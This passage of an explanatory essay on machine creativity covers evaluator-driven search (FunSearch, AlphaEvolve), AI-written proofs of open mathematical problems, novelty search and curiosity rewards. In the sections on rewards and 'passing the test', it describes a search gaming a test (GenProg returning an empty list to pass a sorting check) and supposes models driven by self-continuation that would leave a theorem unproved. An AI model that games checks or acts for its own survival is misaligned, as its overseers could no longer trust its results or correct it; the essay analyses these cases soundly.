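If a model produces eight triples, and three are wrong, two are memorised and one is a duplicate, it scores 2/8. There is little room to dispute this score, unlike a judge's opinion of a poem.

Ordinary language-model training does badly on these tasks because the model is given both children before it has to predict the parent. That makes the parent easy to predict, so the model gets no practice in choosing a parent first. Instead, it has to learn which children can follow which, and there are about 5 × 500 × 500 = 1.25 million such pairs, compared with 2,500 links between parents and children. In most of the experiments, the model's main fault was repeating its training data.

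Nagarajan and colleagues then trained a model to predict all the tokens of an answer at once, so that it could not use earlier tokens to predict later ones. On the two combinational tasks, this multi-token training raised the algorithmic creativity of Gemma, a 2024 model with two billion weights, nearly fivefold. A much smaller text diffusion model also scored up to five times higher than an ordinary language model of similar size. Multi-token training helped small language models less, and sometimes not at all.

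Nagarajan and colleagues also changed where the randomness enters. Normally, the program draws each token at random from the model's predicted probabilities. In seed-conditioning, each training example begins with a meaningless random string, and the model gets a new random string when it is used. The answers then varied even when the program always took the most probable token. In the larger model, random drawing without seeds gave almost no creativity on this measure. The researchers don't know why seeds work so well. One of their guesses is that a seed settles several connected choices in advance, so the model doesn't have to make them token by token.

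In these experiments, a different training method and a string of random characters made new answers more varied, which one might have expected to require curiosity or ambition. The tasks were tiny, however, and the gain in variety was slight in a trial on summarising news articles. Every new answer still followed the rules behind the training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues call the skills they measured necessary for creativity but far from sufficient. They did not test reinforcement learning or models that reason at length before answering.

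### People and models on creativity tests

Tests designed for people give models a wider range of material. *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with Chinese participants and three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the first, 100 people had two minutes each to think of creative uses for a newspaper and a brick. Each model did the task 100 times, each time giving as many ideas as the person it was paired with. Human raters scored the ideas on seven-point scales.

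The models' ideas were more novel than people's, by about a third of a point for the two older models and 0.6 points for GPT-4o. People's ideas were 0.2 to 0.3 points more appropriate than the older models' ideas, but did not differ significantly from GPT-4o's in appropriateness. In a second experiment, 61 people and the same models looked for a word that connects three others, such as "cake" for "cream", "baking" and "wedding". The models were more accurate than people by about 19, 26 and 35 percentage points, with GPT-4o again the best. They also did better than people on riddles that require a change of viewpoint, but worse on creative writing.

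Zhang and colleagues also tested some of the steps that lead to creative work. The models' associations stayed closer to their starting point than people's did, and the models were worse at choosing the most creative idea from a set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' high scores probably come from "non-creative mechanisms". This conclusion is about how the models produced their ideas, and it doesn't make the uses they listed for a brick less original. Their weakness in choosing is more relevant to what motives contribute, because it suggests that these models were better at producing ideas than at choosing among them.

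Other comparisons of people and models have produced conflicting results. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews studies in which people did better and studies in which models did, and attributes the contradictions partly to differences in procedure, the age of the models and the motivation of the human participants. A student given two minutes to list uses for a brick may not try very hard, so a model's higher score on such a test doesn't show that it would beat someone who cared about the result.

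High scores may also mean different things in people and in models. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) examines how models do well on tests that score answers by how unrelated their words are. It mentions earlier work in which researchers found the weights that matter for such a test and strengthened them. The model's score rose, and human judges rated its longer writing as more creative. The researchers changed the weights directly, without offering the model a prize or a rival.

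The models in Zhang's study had a goal in one sense, because the instructions asked for creative uses. They had also been through post-training, which can narrow the variety of a model's answers. But the instructions didn't mention any benefit to the model or any competitor to outdo.

### Whether recombination can change the rules

So far, all the examples are combinational or exploratory. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies even a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo as exploratory because the rules of Go stayed the same. Its examples of transformational creativity include Einstein's relativity and non-Euclidean geometry. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) reports critics' view that generative AI can produce only "incremental creativity" because it depends on existing data.

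Franceschelli and Musolesi give a more exact version of this argument. A language model is a probabilistic model of what people have written, so its output will keep to a field's defining assumptions rather than change or drop one. Giving the model tools doesn't help, because people designed the tools around the field as it already is. An agent might in theory escape this limit by writing its own tools, but the same language model would be writing them. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) uses a theory of how concepts grow to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that models recombine impressively but can form new abstractions only in directions that patterns in their training data already support. The paper offers this as an interpretation and does not test it.

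The claim that a generator with no goal cannot produce anything new is probably too strong. A standard language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so no text is strictly out of its reach. That alone doesn't show much, since random typing could also produce a new geometry eventually. The remaining questions are how likely the model is to produce such text and whether anything would pick out the good text when it appeared.

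A better reply is that people can write rules down, and a model can recombine written rules as it recombines anything else. Kekulé's ring, for example, changed the rules of chemistry by combining two familiar ideas. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns this into a procedure. The model proposes new rules while keeping the requirements that define the problem, then looks for solutions under those rules. The procedure keeps a change only if it preserves the original difficulty and allows a meaningfully different set of solutions. This shows that a model can take the steps Boden describes, though deciding which new rules are worth having is still harder.

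The argument may also prove too much, since scientists learn their fields from earlier people's work too, and nobody concludes that they can't go beyond it. A defender could answer that scientists also run experiments, which sometimes produce results that nobody had written down. That difference is real, but programs can get such results too, and some systems have made mathematical discoveries by automatically checking a model's proposals.

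Nobody has a good test for transformational creativity, and Franceschelli and Musolesi think that testing for it may be an unsolvable problem. The simplest diffusion model shows why. Someone who saw only an all-black image and an all-white one might infer the rule that every picture has a single colour. The local model breaks that rule in nearly every picture it makes, and three-legged trousers break a rule too. Few people would call either a transformation on the scale of Kekulé's, because breaking a rule is easy and the new rule has to be worth something, which a model that only generates cannot check.

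Even if generators never get beyond recombination, that wouldn't show that they need to be self-interested or competitive. Franceschelli and Musolesi attribute the limit to the data and the kind of model. Wanting to beat a rival model would not by itself supply an assumption that the training data lacks, although it might give an agent a reason to keep looking for one.

### Motives in the training data

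One might object that these systems depend on the motives of the people who made their training data. The pictures of clothes in Kamb and Ganguli's experiments come from a shop's catalogue, and somebody took them to sell the clothes. Language models learn from text that people often wrote for money, for attention or to win an argument. On this view, the models only rearrange what human ambition has produced, and without that ambition they would have nothing to rearrange.

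It is largely true that a generator's output depends on the work of motivated people. A generated shirt looks like a shirt because of photographs of real shirts, and a language model's best sentences owe a great deal to people who worked hard on theirs. But the original claim was that the system creating something must have such motives itself, and the source of its material doesn't establish that. A collage artist who cuts up advertisements depends on the advertisers' wish to make money, but she doesn't need to share that wish.

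Some of the evidence also comes from training data that reflect almost no human motives. The local model makes a huge number of new patterns from an all-black square and an all-white square, though it is hard to say what those patterns would be good for. The tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues are better evidence. Their data are artificial networks of points and links, and each new answer is original and passes an exact test of correctness. The researchers had motives for designing the tasks, but the training examples contain no record of people striving for anything.

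The objection is stronger for models that learn from human writing. Predicting what a jealous or ambitious character will say next is easier with some representation of what such a person wants. A language model may therefore have learned a good deal about self-interest and rivalry, and may draw on it when it writes. Representing a motive is different from having one, since a novelist can portray a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Still, motives are harder to rule out for a language model than for a program that assembles shirts from patches of pixels.

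## Proposing solutions and testing them against a fixed score

A language model may propose a hundred solutions to a problem, nearly all of them wrong, and still be very useful if a program can tell which ones work. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) showed this with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. Its best-known result concerns the search for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In two dimensions the grid has 9 points, and the largest cap set has 4. In eight dimensions it has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

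The researchers wrote a program that goes through the grid and adds each point that doesn't complete a line. The model wrote only the part that decides which points to try first. A second program counted the points in the result. That count is a fixed score because it depends only on the candidate, not on how rivals do or whether the candidate is unusual.

### The loop in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs in any programming language. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe roughly these steps:

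1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, and a language model proposes changes to them.
3. The evaluator runs each changed program and scores it.
4. The best of the programs that work go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until somebody stops the run or the computing budget runs out.

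The language model generates variations, and the evaluator selects among them. The database is mainly responsible for moving the search away from what already works. If AlphaEvolve kept only its single best program, every prompt would start from that program and the search might soon produce little but near copies, as Gross's designers did after a five-star rating. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve can keep several separate populations, or the best program of each length or complexity. A long, clumsy program can then stay in the database even though a short one scores higher, and a later change may turn it into something better.

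The search persists because a loop keeps running until its budget is used up. Gross's designers tended to quit once they had little chance of winning, but the loop runs the same way after ten thousand failures as after one. The programs compete for places in the database, but no step requires a program or the model to want to win.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The standard method for two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7 multiplications but more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

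Any method of this kind forms a number of products, each of a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and a weighted sum of entries from the second:

mᵣ = (Σᵢ uᵣᵢ aᵢ) × (Σⱼ vᵣⱼ bⱼ)

It then adds up these products, again with weights, to get each entry of the answer:

cₖ = Σᵣ wᵣₖ mᵣ

The method is correct if, for every i, j and k,

Σᵣ uᵣᵢ vᵣⱼ wᵣₖ = Tᵢⱼₖ

where T is 1 if aᵢbⱼ belongs in cₖ and 0 if it doesn't. A 4×4 matrix has 16 entries, so there are 16³ = 4,096 equations, and the aim is to satisfy them all with as few products as possible.

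AlphaEvolve started with an ordinary numerical program that sets the weights at random and adjusts them to reduce the errors in the equations. Instead of guessing the weights directly, it rewrote parts of that program, such as how it measures error. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points. It scored each version by the fewest products that gave an exact solution, and by how often the version found a solution with that number. One of the evolved programs found a method with 48 products, which uses complex numbers (numbers that include a square root of –1).

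Anyone can check the result by putting the weights into the 4,096 equations. The saving grows with matrix size because the method works on blocks as well as on single numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns means applying the method five times, since 4⁵ = 1,024. This takes 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications instead of 49⁵ (about 282 million), or roughly 10 per cent fewer.

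Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic turned the method into one that also takes 48 multiplications but uses only fractions instead of complex numbers. The record excludes methods that assume a × b equals b × a, such as the one Abraham Waksman published in 1970, which takes only 46 multiplications. That assumption holds for numbers but generally not for matrices, so his method can't multiply larger matrices block by block.

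Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

### Proofs of open problems in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were also writing proofs, usually checked with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Lean accepts or rejects a finished proof but gives no score for being close. An agent therefore has to judge its own progress much of the time, whereas AlphaEvolve can follow small improvements in its score.

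Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered significant and difficult. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

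Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with bigger budgets, and across all of them it solved 5 problems. These attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for as little as $47, but solved two others only once in three attempts. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, produced no solutions. More computing therefore helped somewhat, but repeated attempts alone were not enough to solve most of these problems.

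The total has risen quickly since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, whether by humans or AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which would make its success rate roughly 9 per cent even if every manuscript were right. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI attributes almost all the results to a single agent working from a single prompt, so few can have depended on rivalry between agents.

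By OpenAI's count, 300 main results have been formalised and checked in Lean out of 719 manuscripts, or 42 per cent, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). That total excludes three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the day after publication because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

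Independent reviewers have reached mixed verdicts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only 7 of interest. Lean had verified just one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Some of the manuscripts are so badly written that experts can't follow them.

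The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the hypothesis but far beyond what anyone had proved before. The proof has a Lean version, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have also worked through it.

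On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its main library checked it with several independent programs. They certified both the proof and the wording of the theorem, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still lists the problem as open. Because Alpöge and Claude worked together, the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

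Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not how original it is. Leech and colleagues note that the 7/8 paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like Boden's combinational creativity. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release, from August, used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Mathematicians are still working out whether Alpöge's proof contains either.

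### What a reward reveals about a model's goals

None of the scores described here includes anything about the system's survival, resources or standing. The evaluator counts points or multiplications, and Lean checks a proof. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics, the reward can be just as simple:

reward = 1 if the checker accepts the answer, 0 if it doesn't

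A model trained this way may still have self-interested or competitive motives. One model might aim to prove the theorem, another to make the checker accept its answer, and a third to do well so that its developers will keep it running. As long as only a correct proof passes, all three have reason to write one. They would then get the same reward, so the training program could not distinguish them.

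The same example shows that success is not evidence of a self-interested motive, since the model that cares only about the theorem does just as well. Watching a model work doesn't help much either. Alpöge wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" towards the end of the proof, but this describes how the collaboration felt to him, not what Claude wanted, if it wanted anything. Better evidence would come from situations where the three models would behave differently, for example if the third could keep itself running only by leaving the theorem unproved.

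AlphaEvolve's score affects the model less directly. It determines which programs stay in the database, but the search doesn't need to adjust the language model's weights, so the score need not train a goal into the model. Earlier training may still have done so, and the prompt certainly gives the model the goal of improving the program.

Such loops can work without a language model that someone might suspect of hidden ambitions. Engineers were getting useful designs from them long before language models were any good. In the 2000s, a NASA team designed an antenna for three small satellites by changing candidate designs at random and keeping those that did best in simulation. The antenna looked like a bent paper clip and flew in 2006. No part of that process could plausibly have wanted anything, so a fixed score and a source of variation can be enough to produce something original and effective.

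### Who chooses the problem

NASA's engineers still had to decide that they needed an antenna and what it should do. Users of AlphaEvolve must also decide what they want and how to specify it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studies how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scores that guided the search towards valid solutions. Good tests are also expensive. Epoch AI has a separate collection of open problems, each with its own checking program, and its *FrontierMath* reports that the main cost of the collection is paying mathematicians to write them.

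People can choose problems for competitive reasons. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI says it then spent millions of dollars on computing. The company's wish not to fall behind a rival therefore helped determine which problems the model tried and how long it kept trying, but on this account the model need not have known about the rivalry.

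In the October manuscripts, a model may have chosen some of the problems as well. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, a model did part of a job that people did in all the earlier examples. Its reasons for picking those questions would still be unknown, and it may have been following an instruction to list promising ones.

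### Passing the test without doing the job

A search finds whatever scores well, which may not be what its designers wanted. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. One involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. Researchers gave it a broken list-sorting program and tested whether the program's output was in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed the test because it contains nothing out of order.

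Given the list 3, 1, 2, a correct sorting program returns 1, 2, 3. The repaired program returned an empty list for this and every other input. A better test would also check that the output contains the same items as the input, which is obvious after seeing the empty list, but the researchers hadn't thought of it beforehand. We don't need to suppose that GenProg was lazy or dishonest, because an empty list got full marks on the test and the search happened to find a program that returned one.

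The repair was unexpected, and it met the standard the researchers had written down but not the one they had in mind. The intended standard is the one that matters if creativity requires a thing to work as a means to its intended end. Other faults in a score are harder to spot. Small improvements may lead a search into a dead end, and a test can't detect damage it wasn't written to measure.

Lean is much harder to fool, but it checks only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the problem mathematicians care about. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can easily turn a difficult conjecture into a trivial one, and the mistake may go unnoticed when a model proves the trivial version. Bloom therefore reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had translated into Lean by machine, and the Lean organisations certified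 the wording of the Riemann hypothesis separately from its proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October manuscripts, four days after their release, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

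## Search that rewards novelty or learning

A fixed score can mislead a search when the route to the goal first leads away from it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like the opposite of progress. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if following the score is unlikely to lead to a solution in a reasonable time. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates only for being different from earlier ones.

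### A maze with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley tried novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network steers each robot, using sensors for the distance to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary program makes random changes to the networks, gives each robot a fixed time in the maze and breeds new networks from the ones that score highest. The usual score for such a task is

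score = constant − final distance from the goal

Both mazes have dead ends close to the goal, and a robot that drives into one scores well. Later robots would have to take a different route to do better, but the first to try one would stop further from the goal and score worse, so the search tends to drop them.

Novelty search used the same evolutionary program with the same settings, but scored each robot by how far its final position was from those of other robots. A third version assigned scores at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

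| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and the goal-based search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal worked no better than rewarding them at random.

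*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports similar results in even harder mazes. In the most deceptive maze, goal-based search and random search failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. A variant that rewards robots for deviating from predictions based on recent generations succeeded in 67.

### How novelty search measures difference

The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record:

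novelty(x) = [dist(x, n₁) + … + dist(x, nₖ)] / k

The record includes the behaviours of the current robots and an archive of earlier behaviours that were very novel when they first appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to keep returning to behaviours it has already explored.

Suppose the robots move along a corridor, earlier ones have stopped at positions 1, 2 and 3, and k is 2. If a new robot stops at 7, its two nearest neighbours on record are 4 and 5 units away, so its novelty is their average, 4.5. A robot that stops at 3.5 is 0.5 and 1.5 units from its nearest neighbours and scores only 1.0. If the goal were at 4, a goal-based score would prefer the robot at 3.5. A position's novelty falls once it is on record, so a second robot that stops at 7 scores only 2.0, because its nearest neighbours are 0 and 4 units away.

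Rewarding novelty pushes a search away from what already works. Gross's designers made near copies of their five-star logos until a strong rival appeared, but under a novelty score a near copy earns almost nothing, however good the original was. The procedure is still competitive, since the program breeds from the most novel robots, and a robot's novelty depends on where the others stopped. But the robots have no sensors for one another, so they can't be trying to outdo each other, and the score doesn't reward self-protection.

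Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty eventually has to move beyond pointless variations, because simple behaviours run out. At first, a two-legged robot can do something new by falling over in a different way, but once the search has recorded the easy falls, the robot has to stay upright for a while to produce new behaviour. In their experiments, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those from a goal-based search.

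### Choosing what counts as different

Simple behaviours run out only if the surroundings limit what a robot can do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could drive into empty space, where stopping in a slightly different place always counted as new but taught them nothing about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 per cent of runs, which was not significantly better than the goal-based search. Most new behaviours in the open space were worthless, and the novelty score could not distinguish them from useful ones. The walls of the closed maze had prevented some of these worthless behaviours.

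The measure of difference also affects the search, in ways that are hard to predict. Recording 200 points along each robot's path instead of only the last one made no significant difference in Lehman and Stanley's tests, although the extra detail might have swamped the search with irrelevant information. Novelty search could also solve the maze when the program recorded only which quarter of it a robot ended in. It did much worse, with 11 successes in 40 runs, when the program recorded only the robot's distance from the goal. That measure treats two robots as identical if they are equally far from the goal, even when one is in a dead end and the other is on the right path. A good measure therefore has to distinguish the behaviours that lead towards a solution from those that don't, and people usually have to choose the measure before they know which behaviours will do so.

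*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) makes a more general version of this point. When there are more possible things than a system could ever encounter, almost everything it encounters is new in some detail. Whether something counts as novel then depends entirely on which details the measure of novelty ignores. Two photographs of the same wall differ in thousands of pixels, but most people would say the second shows nothing new.

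Novelty search also needs a test of success. In the maze experiments, the program checked whether each robot had reached the goal, although it used the result only to decide when to stop. The standard definition of creativity requires both originality, which the novelty score measured, and effectiveness, which the goal check tested.

### One winner for each kind

Quality-diversity search rewards performance and difference together. In the version called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced, a person first chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest. For robots, these might be speed, height and weight. The features divide the possible robots into cells, such as "tall and light". The program fills some cells with random designs and then repeats three steps:

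1. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the design there.
2. It tests the copy and works out which cell it belongs in.
3. It keeps the copy if that cell is empty or the copy outperforms the design already there, which it then discards.

For example, suppose the best light robot so far runs at 10 metres a minute and the best heavy one at 2. This method would keep a new heavy robot that runs at 3, although it is far slower than the light one, but reject a new light robot that runs at 9. An ordinary search for speed would probably have dropped the heavy robots early. Mouret and Clune credit Lehman and Stanley with comparing such a search to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers.

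Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. The features were a network's total connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs with equal numbers of trials, MAP-Elites covered more of the possible kinds of network than a standard evolutionary search, random sampling or an earlier method that combined novelty with local competition. It also found better single networks than the standard search, even though the standard search aimed only to find the best network.

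Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four of the good networks and found that their lineages often passed through distant parts of the map. This may explain the advantage, since a mediocre network of one kind could be a step towards an excellent one of another. They call the paper a preliminary draft and say that they will repeat the experiments, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. AlphaEvolve uses the same idea when it keeps the best program of each length.

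Designs in MAP-Elites do compete, but each can replace only the current occupant of its own cell. The method works partly because unlike designs don't compete with each other. This is some evidence that more competition doesn't always make a search more inventive, even when competition is only a procedure and not a motive.

### Rewarding what a system learns

Novelty search compares a behaviour with earlier behaviours, but a program can also base a reward on what the system has learned. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data are interesting to a learner for as long as it is finding shorter ways to describe them. The reward is the number of bits that learning saves:

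reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose a program needs 1,000 bits to store its past observations and then finds a pattern in them. Stating the pattern takes 40 bits, and recording what the pattern doesn't explain takes another 860. The total falls to 900, so the reward is 100. If the program finds no further patterns in the same observations, it has to look elsewhere for more reward. Schmidhuber's example from science is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that greatly shortens the description of every falling apple.

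Pure noise gives no reward because the program still needs 1,000 bits to describe it, however long it studies it. A dark room gives no reward either, because the program can describe unchanging darkness in a few bits almost from the start.

Schmidhuber's first curious programs, in 1990, used a simpler reward. They received more reward the worse their predictions were, on the assumption that they would learn from their mistakes. This fails when the mistakes have nothing to teach. For example, if each of the 1,000 pixels on a screen turns black or white at random in every frame, even the best possible predictor gets about 500 of them wrong each time. A program that receives a point for every error would get about 500 points a frame indefinitely and have no incentive to look away. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. In 1991 Schmidhuber began to reward improvement in prediction instead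 of error.

He also applies the theory to people, arguing that composers, comedians and physicists all look for patterns that their audience or field has not yet learned. He says the reward of finding these patterns is separate from the praise and money that some artists also want. His evidence about people is mostly anecdotal, and he proposes experiments to test the theory. He has better evidence about programs, citing experiments in which a curiosity reward helped them collect rewards for outside tasks sooner.

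A system rewarded for compression progress has to learn something before it can tell whether learning it was worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress can predict future progress. They prove that, for an idealised learner, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and their experiments with three very simple kinds of computer show the same trend. A system could use this pattern to decide when to persist and when to give up, without any concern for its own standing or survival.

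### Language models as judges of interest

Neither reward separates an important discovery from a trivial one that is new or easy to learn, so some researchers ask a language model what is interesting. According to Herrmann and Schmidhuber, OMNI, an early system of this kind, is based on the idea that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has probably learned a lot about what people find worthwhile.

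*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested such judgements against mathematicians' choices. These were the theorems in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean, that people had marked as main results, put on lists of important theorems or given names. One method rated the theorems with a language model. The other combined simple measurements, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement and the number of earlier results the proof depends on. The figures below give the chance that each method ranks a chosen theorem above one that was not chosen. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

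| Method | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| All simple measurements | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model, shown the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Simple measurements and language model | 81% | 87% | 84% |

When the model could also see the proof, it matched the simple measurements on main results and named theorems and did better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes that lead to the model having learned which theorems people teach and survey. The model also did better on ordinary mathematical papers, where much of a proof's structure is implicit. It scored 67 per cent at picking out the results that authors stated in their introductions, while measurements of the proofs scored 63 per cent.

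The judge was much weaker on finer choices. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of important theorems, for example by restricting them to a special case. With the trivial variants left out, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45 per cent of groups, against 26 per cent by chance. On new definitions it scored only 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. Definitions matter especially for transformational creativity, because a new concept can change which questions researchers can ask. Gangloff found that mathematicians value definitions mainly for how people later use them, which neither method could predict. His judges were models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

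In *SENSEI* (2025), a model that handles both images and text compares pairs of scenes, and its preferences guide an agent's exploration. In one task from a dungeon game, the agent needed between ten and a hundred times less experience than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. But unlike PPO, the agent also learned a model of its surroundings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preferences. For a simulated robot desk, the researchers also wrote their own rules for what was interesting, such as an open drawer or a moving block, to show how well the method could do with error-free judgments. These rules closely followed the tasks the robot would later perform, so what they counted as interesting was mostly what was useful to the designers.

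Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) made a closer comparison in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. Their learner practised 256 goals in Craftax, a game about gathering materials, making tools and staying alive. The baseline chose goals by learning progress, favouring those on which the learner had recently improved. That rule ignores whether practising one goal would help with others, and it can't distinguish a goal just out of reach from a hopeless one, since the learner has made no progress on either.

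Before training began, a language model estimated how much each goal would help with others. If it rated collecting wood at 0.8 for helping to build a table, and having a table at 0.5 for helping to make a pickaxe, then collecting wood would get credit of 0.8 for the table and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the pickaxe, before a discount for longer chains. The program combined this credit with the learner's measured progress, and also used the model's estimate of whether a goal was within reach yet.

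The gains were largest when the researchers wanted the learner to master one particular goal. In those cases, the language model's advice led to substantial progress on some goals where the baseline had made little or none. Across all 256 goals, a learner limited to basic actions learned only slightly faster with the advice, while one that could reuse whole skills gained more and kept its lead to the end of training. The model chose among goals that people had written, so it did only part of the work of choosing problems.

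Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that a language model predicts what a person would find worth learning, which may not be what would teach an artificial system the most. They add that current models have no special ability to estimate how much they could still learn from something. A judge that imitates human taste may have little basis for its judgments in areas that people have not explored.

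### A synthetic stand-in for interest

One could object that all of these programs have only a synthetic stand-in for interest. Somebody who likes mazes enjoys solving them and might be disappointed if you took the maze away. Novelty search only raises a score that an engineer chose and could replace with a different one. On this view, terms like "curiosity" and "intrinsic motivation" make the programs sound more like people than they are.

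Some researchers define the terms in a way that largely avoids the objection. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) defines an intrinsic motivation as any process that can drive a system to acquire knowledge and skills without extrinsic motivation. The definition does not require the system to enjoy learning. Baldassarre notes that hunger returns after a meal, whereas curiosity about a particular fact tends to disappear for good once the animal or robot has learned it. Compression progress is like curiosity in this respect, because the program gets no further reward from a pattern it has already learned. Baldassarre also says that the function of a robot's motivations is to be useful to its user, so a critic could accept his account and still say that the interest is the user's.

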